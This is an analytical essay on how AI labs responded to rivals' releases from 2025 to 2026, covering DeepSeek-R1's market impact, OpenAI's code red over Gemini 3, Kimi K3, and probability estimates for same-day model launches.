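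DeepSeek-R1, a cheap open model, threatened companies with quite different businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models whose weights they keep private, and a customer who can get similar answers from a free model has less reason to pay them. William Falcon, who runs a platform for open models, told Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, that this put the companies' valuations in question. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion, and Anthropic was raising money at a $60 billion valuation. Falcon expected smaller sellers such as Mistral and Cohere to suffer most because they had less revenue. Meta gave its Llama models away, so it had few sales to lose, but it had spent two years presenting itself as the leader in open models, a position another developer told Goldman was Meta's "to lose."

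Rapid imitation made matters worse for all of them. According to Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek*, OpenAI's rivals used to need months or longer to work out how it had made an advance, and the techniques might take a year to reach free models. R1 matched o1 about four months after o1 appeared. Such a short lead is worth much less to a company that makes its money by selling its models.

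R1 was a published technique as well as a competitor's product, which makes it harder to show that other labs were reacting to a rival. Falcon expected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to copy DeepSeek's efficiency methods within days. A lab that copies the methods because they work would have done the same if a university had published them. In that case, the labs' similar behavior has a common cause in the published methods, and only the hurry and the public promises that accompanied the copying point to rivalry.

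### The sell-off of 27 January

On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company. An index of American semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3 percent. Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could train and run such a model so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed. Shares in companies that buy the chips did much better. Meta's rose 1.9 percent and Amazon's were almost unchanged, although Microsoft's and Alphabet's fell.

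The market took a week to react to R1 and even longer to react to the $5.576 million cost figure, which DeepSeek had published in December 2024. Over the weekend before the crash, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. As with ChatGPT in 2022, the number of users got attention that the technology had not. Taboga does not try to measure how much of the fall R1 caused, and he notes that companies were also reporting earnings at the time.

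Some people in the industry thought investors had overreacted. Daniel Newman, an analyst who spoke to Goldman, doubted that labs would go from buying billions of dollars' worth of chips to needing a few hundred. Aaron Jacobson, an investor at the venture capital firm NEA, told Fortune (2025) that R1 was "a gut check relative to valuations" but probably not an "extinction" moment for the firms that had put billions into DeepSeek's competitors.

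### Meta's war rooms

Meta began responding before the crash. The Information, a technology news site, reported on Sunday 26 January that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, gives their tasks:

- Two teams were to work out how High-Flyer had lowered the cost of training and running DeepSeek's models, so that Meta could use the same methods for Llama.
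- One team was to find out what data DeepSeek had used for training.
- One team was to consider how Meta could restructure Llama along the lines of DeepSeek's models.

Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might outperform the next, unreleased version of Llama. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company had regularly evaluated all competing models since it formed its generative AI group. The report drew on information from employees. According to The Decoder, the first account of Meta's scramble came from an anonymous post on Blind, an app where staff discuss their employers.

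Meta was probably reacting to DeepSeek-R1, since routine evaluation does not usually need four emergency teams. It is less clear how much the reaction changed. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, about ten weeks after the teams became public, which is too short a time to design and train a new family of large models from scratch. The teams could have affected the later stages of training and the cost of running the models. But their tasks resemble ordinary research on a competitor's published work, done faster and with more people, and none of the four was asked to build something Meta had not already intended to build.

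### What OpenAI brought forward and what it had already planned

On the evening of the crash, Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. Axios covered it under the headline *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), and readers could easily have concluded that the frenzy led to the release.

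OpenAI's earlier announcements show that R1 did not determine when the company launched o3-mini. In December 2024, Altman said that OpenAI planned to launch the model around the end of January, according to Quartz. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, he posted that OpenAI had finalised a version and expected to ship it in "a couple of weeks" (Windows Central, 2025). OpenAI launched it two weeks later, on 31 January. The company maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, and these dates support that claim.

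R1 may still have affected the terms on which OpenAI offered o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) announced that free users could use a reasoning model in ChatGPT for the first time, and it raised the daily limit for Plus subscribers from 50 messages to 150. Altman's post of 17 January had mentioned a simultaneous launch for developers and ChatGPT users, but not free access. DeepSeek was by then offering R1 for free in its app, so free access is the part of the launch that rivalry explains best. However, o3-mini also cost less to run than o1, which gave OpenAI a good reason of its own to offer it for free.

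Days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool based on the larger o3 model that carries out research for the user. This could be one of the releases that Altman promised to pull forward, but there was no public launch date to compare it with. The promise itself is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up its releases, because the company needed to reassure investors. It was then negotiating to raise $40 billion at a valuation of up to $300 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*. In the same post, Altman also wrote that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap, a line that Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* quotes but many reports left out. Altman said in December 2025 that OpenAI had also declared a code red over DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025), but he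 did not say what staff had dropped to deal with it.

OpenAI's change of policy on hidden reasoning is a clearer reaction. The company had shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning and had threatened to ban people who tried to extract the rest, partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. R1 showed its reasoning in full. Within a week of launching o3-mini, OpenAI began showing more of that model's reasoning, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. OpenAI still hid the raw text, and it added a processing step that simplified the text, removed reasoning the company considered unsafe and translated it into the user's language.

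Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, described the trade-off in an online discussion with users. He wrote that showing all of the reasoning "leads to competitive distillation", but that at least the most active users wanted to see it. Fear of being copied gave OpenAI a reason to hide the reasoning, but hiding it was unattractive when a competitor displayed it. OpenAI had launched o3-mini with the old policy only a week earlier, and Weil's comment shows that the company was considering competitors when it decided to change that policy.

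OpenAI moved more slowly on open weights. On the day of the o3-mini launch, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that this was "not our current highest priority". He also expected the company to keep a smaller lead than in previous years (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight reasoning models and its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. R1 could have influenced the decision to build gpt-oss as well as the release date, since six months was enough time to train a model for the purpose and Altman had already linked open-source strategy to DeepSeek.

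Taboga lists gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the open-weight models that American companies released in response to R1. The case for Google is weaker because it released the first Gemma models in February 2024, eleven months before R1, and its later ones continued that line.

### Spending plans that did not fall

The investors who sold Nvidia would have been right only if the big technology companies had cut their spending on data centres. Companies had announced several large plans before the sell-off. On 3 January, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme, on 21 January, the day after R1's release. On 24 January, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend as much as $65 billion in 2025. Companies negotiate projects of this size over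 months, so R1 can hardly have caused the Stargate and Meta plans.

The announcements that followed the crash are more informative, because by then executives knew about R1 and knew that investors doubted them. In the first week of February, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. Meta kept its plan. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had already argued for continued spending by invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it efficiently. Microsoft sells computing power, so he had an interest in that conclusion.

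Demand grew after R1's release. By Taboga's figures, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. He also uses estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, where weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Over that period, the amount of text handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew nearly fortyfold, even though their share fell from 64 to 23 percent. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, so the fall in share probably overstates what happened among ordinary users and large firms.

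These figures fit Nadella's argument, but they do not show that R1 increased spending. Companies were already planning to spend more, and they went ahead even though R1 gave them a reason to stop. In Richardson's terms, their plans seem to have depended on ambition and on the other big spenders, and hardly at all on a rival that spent very little.

### Price cuts and a holiday launch in China

DeepSeek had set off a more direct reaction among Chinese companies in early May 2024, when it released its V2 model and charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, offered a model for 0.8 yuan about a week later. On 21 May, Alibaba cut the prices of its Qwen models by up to 97 percent, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent followed the next day.

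A common cause, such as better chips and software, cannot account for this sequence. These make models cheaper to run over time, but the cost did not fall by 97 percent in the fortnight before Alibaba's announcement. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in an interview that July that his company had set its price slightly above its costs and had not expected larger companies to follow. He thought that some of them were selling at a loss. These companies were competing for the same Chinese developers under the same government, so international rivalry is not needed to explain the price cuts. The cuts applied to models the companies already had, so they are weak evidence about whether any company trained its next model sooner. The price war may even have slowed some of them down, since a company that gives its product away has less money for research.

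Alibaba reacted again on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, when it announced Qwen2.5-Max and claimed that it outperformed DeepSeek-V3. That day was the first of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are on holiday and companies avoid launching products. Alibaba cannot have trained such a large model in nine days, and it compared the model with V3, released in December, rather than with R1. The work must therefore have begun before R1's release, but DeepSeek's sudden fame most likely determined the announcement date.

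Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi chatbot, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so neither company can have been reacting to the other's release. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that a model could be trained to reason at length, and both companies had spent the following months working on that idea.

### Kimi K3 and the releases that followed in July 2026

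The next similar shock came on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, ranking third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compares how markets responded to K3 and R1.

| Change in price | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
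|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Broad indices fell by almost the same amount after the release of R1 in 2025 and K3 in 2026, but the biggest losses moved from chip suppliers to two other Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax. Taboga attributes the difference to what investors could infer from each release. R1 was evidence that AI might need far less computing power. K3 was not, since Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, much closer to what American labs charged. Running the whole set of tests cost 29 percent less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was about half as fast. K3 therefore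 mattered most to labs that sold similar models and had little else to sell. Zhipu, which had made the highest-scoring open model until that week, was one such lab, whereas Alibaba also had its shops and cloud business.

Taboga presents this as an interpretation and warns against reading the figures as effects of the two releases. The July window also included a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Those events are less likely to explain the large difference between Zhipu and Alibaba, because both are Chinese companies that make AI models and both were exposed to the same news.

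Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand for K3 exceeded its computing capacity. Its shortage of chips limited how many customers it could take, which gave the American labs some time.

They released new models quickly anyway. A few days after K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which moved to the top of the same index, and Google released several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators have speculated that American labs hold back finished models and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga writes that the sequence of events is consistent with this strategy but that "no public evidence confirms it".

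K3 could have affected only the release date of Opus 5, and the labs release models so often that coincidence is a serious possibility. If three American labs each released an important model every two months, independently of one another, there would be about a 30 percent chance of at least one such release in any given week. A short gap between two launches is therefore weak evidence of a reaction unless something else, such as an earlier schedule, shows that the date moved.

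OpenAI had announced its schedule for o3-mini in December, which settled the question of whether it had held the model back to answer R1. Without that announcement, the release could have looked like a use of a model held in reserve, because OpenAI finished o3-mini before R1 appeared and released it eleven days after. Every lab that tests a model before release has a finished one waiting for some weeks, whether or not it means to use it against a competitor. Showing that Anthropic held Opus 5 back would require an internal plan with a release date later than the actual one, or evidence that the model had been ready for much longer than its testing required.

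## OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3, December 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3, three years after Google declared one over ChatGPT. Journalists had the memo announcing it within a day, and four senior executives later discussed the code red in public, so we know more about what OpenAI ordered than about what Google did in 2022.

### Google's gains in the autumn of 2025

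Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. The model beat OpenAI's models on tests of abstract and visual reasoning and of scientific knowledge, according to The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* (2025). It also set a record on Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to identify human-level AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called it a "great model".

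Google's Gemini app had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 was released. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* connects that growth with Nano Banana, an image generator that Google released in August. By late November, OpenAI faced both a better model and a consumer product that had been gaining on it for months.

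ChatGPT was still far ahead. It had more than 800 million weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, give preliminary figures of 5.84 billion website visits for ChatGPT in November and 1.35 billion for Gemini. They report that ChatGPT's visits fell from the 6 billion reached in October, but November is a day shorter, which is enough to explain the drop. Gemini's visits rose 14 percent despite the shorter month.

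Gemini 3 may also have worried OpenAI's researchers for a technical reason. Google attributed part of the improvement to pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from large amounts of data. Many people in the industry thought that pre-training could bring little further improvement, and there were rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced nothing better than its earlier models. If the rumours were true, Gemini 3 was evidence that the problem lay in how OpenAI was doing pre-training rather than in the method itself. A lab might change its research in response to such evidence even if it had no customers to lose.

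### The memo of 1 December

On Monday 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted the chatbot to be faster and more reliable, to adapt better to individual users and to answer a wider range of questions. Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the people responsible were to hold a daily call and that Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams.

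To make room, OpenAI delayed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for shopping and health (systems that carry out tasks for the user). A week later the Journal added that Altman had told teams to pause work on the Sora video app and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* repeats this without qualification, but OpenAI cannot have stopped developing more capable models, because Altman promised in the memo to release a new reasoning model the following week. He more likely meant that teams should pause longer-term research.

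Several of the delayed projects were supposed to bring in money. OpenAI had told investors that it would break even by 2030, and Kahn and colleagues list advertising and e-commerce among the revenue sources it was counting on. According to someone briefed on his thinking, Altman accepted the delay because he believed that a competitive threat, like a pandemic, must be fought early and hard. As under McNamara's rule, a company that thinks this way may overreact. Ten days after the memo, Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*. He was speaking on the day of the launch, when he had good reason to sound calm. But if he was right, the fear had been exaggerated from the start, because OpenAI could hardly have repaired much in ten days.

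### Whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. On the company's own test of professional tasks, the new model matched or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, against 53.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, adds that outside companies had been testing the model for "several weeks", so OpenAI had finished it before the memo. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, notes that GPT-5.2's training data ran to 31 August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI had evidently begun preparing a substantial update well before anyone outside Google could use Gemini 3.

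The Verge's sources gave a different account of the release date. They said OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the launch up because of pressure from competitors, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*. Executives rejected this too. They told reporters that the model was not a response to Gemini 3, since OpenAI develops several releases at once and had worked on this one for many months (Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

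Their argument is more about the model than its launch date. A company with several releases in progress can choose which to launch first and when, as *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* also points out. The memo helps to reconcile the two accounts. By 1 December Altman was already promising the model for the next week, so OpenAI had settled on the date by the time it declared the code red. Simo could therefore truthfully say that the code red did not set the date, but Gemini 3, released thirteen days before the memo, could still have led OpenAI to choose it.

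OpenAI had announced o3-mini's schedule in advance, but it announced none for GPT-5.2, and The Verge's sources are unnamed. Still, their account is plausible because OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 so quickly. According to them, OpenAI had already planned the launch for December, so it brought the launch forward by twenty days at most.

### How the code red ended

OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks, longer than previous ones because of the holidays, and expected to end it in late January with a second large product update. On 16 December it released a new image generator to compete with Nano Banana. It does not appear to have publicly announced the end of the code red. On 6 February Altman told staff that ChatGPT's users were again growing by more than 10 percent a month, which Business Today (2026) attributed to the code red. The timing fits, but use also normally picks up after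 the holidays, and OpenAI was trying to raise about $100 billion at the time, so the message could have helped it with investors.

OpenAI returned to advertising sooner than its plan required. On 16 January, 46 days after the memo, it said that it would test advertisements in the following weeks for some American users of the free version and the $8-a-month subscription. Two days earlier, Google had said that it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). OpenAI was still trying to keep its users from moving to Gemini, yet it chose to test something that might annoy them. Its need for revenue explains that decision much better than rivalry does.

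### Shifting effort and raising it

A code red can move people between projects or make the whole company work more. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers, 50 of them working on its chatbot. If it moves 20 others to the chatbot, effort there rises by 40 percent, but the lab's total effort stays the same. If all 100 also work a tenth longer, total effort rises by 10 percent. Only the second change would show up in Richardson's equations.

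OpenAI's executives described the code red as a way to redirect effort. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that the company had declared code reds before to get employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)). In Nolan's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company* (2025), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called the alert "a way of forcing company focus" and said that this was refreshing for a company "doing a bazillion things". He also said that OpenAI wanted faster improvement in chosen areas of its models.

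There is less evidence that people worked harder or that OpenAI spent more. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, guessed that staff might have to cancel their winter plans. An employee who worked on ChatGPT described the mood as focused but not panicked, and welcomed the change because the company had been getting distracted. None of the executives mentioned extra hiring or chips. OpenAI had already made about $1.4 trillion in deals, and Keegan thinks Altman feared being unable to pay for them if ChatGPT became less popular. If so, the code red protected a spending plan that OpenAI had made before Gemini 3 existed.

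Shifting effort to one project can slow a lab's other work. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left in January after clashing with the leadership over resources, according to People Matters' *ChatGPT growth tops 10% as Sam Altman reassures OpenAI employees*. It isn't clear that the code red caused the dispute, but a company that prioritizes a faster and more personal chatbot has fewer people and chips for research that may not be useful for years. This doesn't show whether the frontier as a whole sped up afterwards.

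Rivals, however, see only the product. In the example above, another lab would see the chatbot improve much faster and might conclude that its competitor was investing far more overall. If the lab hired people or rented chips in response, it would still have them after the competitor's engineers returned to their old projects. A temporary shift at one company could therefore lead to a lasting increase in investment at another, though none of OpenAI's competitors is known to have reacted this way that winter.

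### How far to trust a leaked memo

The memo is almost certainly genuine. The Information and The Wall Street Journal both saw it, Bloomberg had its own sources, and OpenAI's executives confirmed the code red on the record. The memo is good evidence of what Altman ordered but weaker evidence of his reasons.

Altman wrote the memo to hurry his staff, and he must have expected it to leak from a company of 3,200 people. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that Altman was being remarkably open about the threat from Google. Most outsiders know the memo only through passages that journalists chose, and some journalists gave a fuller account than others of what OpenAI had delayed.

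The memo also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without Gemini 3, and the company may have begun to react earlier. LLMrefs' *OpenAI declares "code red" as Google catches up in AI race*, a company blog post that retells the Journal's report, says ChatGPT was already under a "code orange", the middle of three levels of urgency. It also says that Altman had warned staff before Gemini 3 came out to expect a rough period, whereas Goldman dates that warning to the last week of November. If the blog is right, the memo of 1 December strengthened a reaction that had begun partly in anticipation of Gemini 3.

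A company's costly decisions are usually better evidence of its motives than its words. Postponing advertising may have cost OpenAI little, however, if the advertisements weren't ready, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the company had already delayed advertising several times during 2025. Lightcap's remark about a bazillion things points to another motive. Managers who already thought that OpenAI had too many projects could have used Gemini 3 as the occasion to postpone some of them. Rivalry explains why the order came in December and concerned ChatGPT better than it explains why so many projects were postponed.

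### The turn to coding in 2026

Altman said in December that he expected to declare a code red "once maybe twice a year for a long time", according to PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'*. OpenAI had already declared code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Its next alarm was also about Anthropic, but OpenAI avoided calling it a code red.

The Journal reported on 16 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, that Simo had told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers and could not let itself be "distracted by side quests". She called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Anthropic had won over programmers and companies with Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits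 software, and Cowork, a similar agent for office work. Simo said that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", but, according to Calcalist, she doubted that declaring codes for everything made much sense.

This was OpenAI's second change of priorities in fifteen weeks, and it took a different direction from the first, in December, when the company had concentrated on its consumer chatbot because Google was gaining there. The investment firm Menlo Ventures already put Anthropic's share of the business market that month at 40 percent and OpenAI's at 27 percent, though Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI disputed the figures. OpenAI seems to have responded to whichever competitor alarmed it most at the time. In "OpenAI re-re-refocuses", the analyst Benedict Evans (2026) argued that the abandoned projects had been attempts to find something harder to copy than a model.

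The change had other causes besides Anthropic. Lightcap had said in December that he woke up every day thinking about business customers. Sora's app had reached first place in Apple's App Store and then failed to keep its audience, so OpenAI had grounds to close it anyway. Coding agents had also become more useful across the industry, which gave any lab that had one a reason to shift towards them. Heath (2026), who interviewed the leaders of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, reports that the company wound down side bets such as Sora because it had realised that these agents could do much more than write code. Codex's weekly users had roughly quadrupled since January, to more than two million, so OpenAI was putting resources into a product that was already growing. Still, Simo named Anthropic when she explained the decision to her staff, and she was giving up a strategy that OpenAI had pursued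 throughout 2025.

OpenAI narrowed its focus gradually. In early April, Simo announced that the company had bought TBPN, a talk show, and a day later she told staff that she was taking medical leave (Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026)). In May, OpenAI put Greg Brockman in charge of its products and began combining ChatGPT and Codex into one, according to a WIRED report quoted in Parekh's *OpenAI's rolling internal 'Code Reds'*. Counting only declared code reds would miss these changes, although they altered OpenAI more than the December code red did. Advertising returned within seven weeks of the December memo, whereas OpenAI closed the Sora app permanently.

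## Rival models released on the same day in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic twice released new models within hours of each other, and reporters described the launches as duels. Such close timing may still be a coincidence, and how likely that is depends on how often the companies release models and on which days.

### The clusters

On Thursday 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later, according to IBM. The news site ForkLog reported that both companies had planned the same date and time and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. This change is the clearest sign of a reaction in any of the year's same-day launches, though it is unclear how Anthropic knew OpenAI's schedule. The Super Bowl that Sunday may also explain the shared date. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* notes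 that the two companies were about to air competing advertisements during the game, so both wanted attention that week.

The next cluster of releases came at the start of September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) adds Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and counts releases from four companies in 72 hours. During the same days, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections, according to Rediff, so safety work helped determine Astra's date.

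On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other, ten days after their chief executives called for a slowdown. The three models were cheaper versions of what the companies already sold, and Nolan (2026) points out in *What AI slowdown?* that none was a major step up in capability. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed as well as Fable 5.1 and cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, its July model. OpenAI set its prices at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6. Both launches fit the companies' own habits, since OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions and Anthropic presented Opus 5.5 as the first of three related models.

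Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a GPT-6 interface the same day, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Only Anthropic had a new model, but the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, in *OpenAI i Anthropic nabízí lepší AI bez placení*, called this a continuation of simultaneous releases.

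In November, the three largest American labs all released flagship models within ten days, but no two on the same day. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the 12th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

### How many coincidences to expect

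If two companies each release a model on 12 of a year's 250 working days and choose their dates independently, they have a 44 percent chance of sharing at least one release day. There are 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of launches, each with a 1 in 250 chance of falling on the same day, so the chance that no pair does is (249/250)^144, or 56 percent. Two launches at random times in the same eight-hour day fall within an hour of each other 23 percent of the time, so the chance that the companies launch within an hour of each other at least once in the year is about 13 percent.

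The real release counts are close to this example. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 14 main models from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta between January and 18 November. OpenAI released several of its models together, so its 14 appeared on about ten days. The period contains 230 weekdays.

Companies also prefer certain weekdays, which makes it considerably more likely that two launches fall on the same day by chance. Of 26 launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026 with a known date, 20 fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If 40 percent of launches happen on Tuesdays, 40 percent on Thursdays and the rest evenly on the other three weekdays, two launches share a weekday one time in three, compared with one time in five if launches were spread evenly over all five.

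| Assumption | At least one shared day | At least one pair within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies, 12 release days each, 250 working days | 44% | 13% |
| OpenAI (10 release days) and Anthropic (12), 230 weekdays | 41% | 12% |
| The same, with Tuesdays and Thursdays favoured | 58% | 18% |
| Any two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (11), weekdays favoured | 93% | 46% |

Given how the 26 dated launches divide among the three companies, chance alone would produce 1.6 shared launch days on average, close to the two that occurred, 5 February and 22 September. The February launches were less than an hour apart, but even that is not very improbable. If half of all launches also go out at one customary time of day, the chance of OpenAI and Anthropic alone launching that close together rises from 18 to about 31 percent.

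The week in September is harder to attribute to chance. If the four companies had spread their releases evenly over the 46 weeks, the probability that all four would release something in the same calendar week at least once would be about 6 percent. But Amar Ujala counted 12 of the year's 44 models in the six weeks from 7 October, about twice the average rate, and September was busy too. A busy autumn makes clusters more likely even if no company is watching another, though it may have shared causes, such as new chips or customers' budgets.

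These calculations use one date per launch, but many launches have two or more, so anyone looking for same-day releases can pick the dates that match. If every launch had both a preview and a general release, there would be four times as many possible pairings, and the probability of OpenAI and Anthropic sharing at least one date would be 97 percent.

### How a company could time a launch

A lab can answer a rival at short notice with a model it is still testing. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, so a working system existed before the launch. OpenAI also delayed Astra, but gave safety as the reason. As with Claude Opus 5 after Kimi K3, no public evidence shows that a lab held back a finished model to release it against a competitor.

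Staged announcements are well documented because companies make them in public. They let a company get news coverage before its product is ready and choose the date of the later stage after seeing what competitors do. Google gave cybersecurity defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and released it generally on 10 November, one day after Fable 5.2 came out. That timing fits this tactic, but it also fits an ordinary plan to test a powerful model with a small group for two weeks.

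Companies can learn from leaks what a competitor is about to release. On the weekend before 2 November, a user's billing record showed that GPT-6.2 Astra was already handling about a fifth of that account's Codex requests. The same weekend, people found a reference to a new Claude model in Anthropic's published code, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026). The leaked name was Claude Mythos 5.5, but Anthropic released the models as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Still, each company could have known by 2 November that the other had a flagship nearly ready. The billing record also weakens TecAdmin's description of GPT-6.2 as OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's release, because customers were using the model at least a week before Fable 5.2 appeared.

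Labs also share cloud partners. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have to prepare their systems before a launch. The new Claude model appeared early in the public catalogue of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Google is in the most delicate position because it both hosts Claude and competes with it. Some of its cloud staff presumably knew when Fable 5.2 was due, but there is no public evidence that they told the people who scheduled Gemini.

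All of these methods shift an announcement by days or weeks without changing the work behind it. The November flagships, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have knowledge cutoffs of June and 18 May 2026, five and six months before their launches. Labs keep training a model after they stop collecting new text for it, so development did not end on those dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic must have been preparing the models well before the September launches. If rivalry made them work faster, the evidence would be in their plans and budgets from that spring, and the week of the launch provides almost none.

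### How often the lead changed

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index from then through June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

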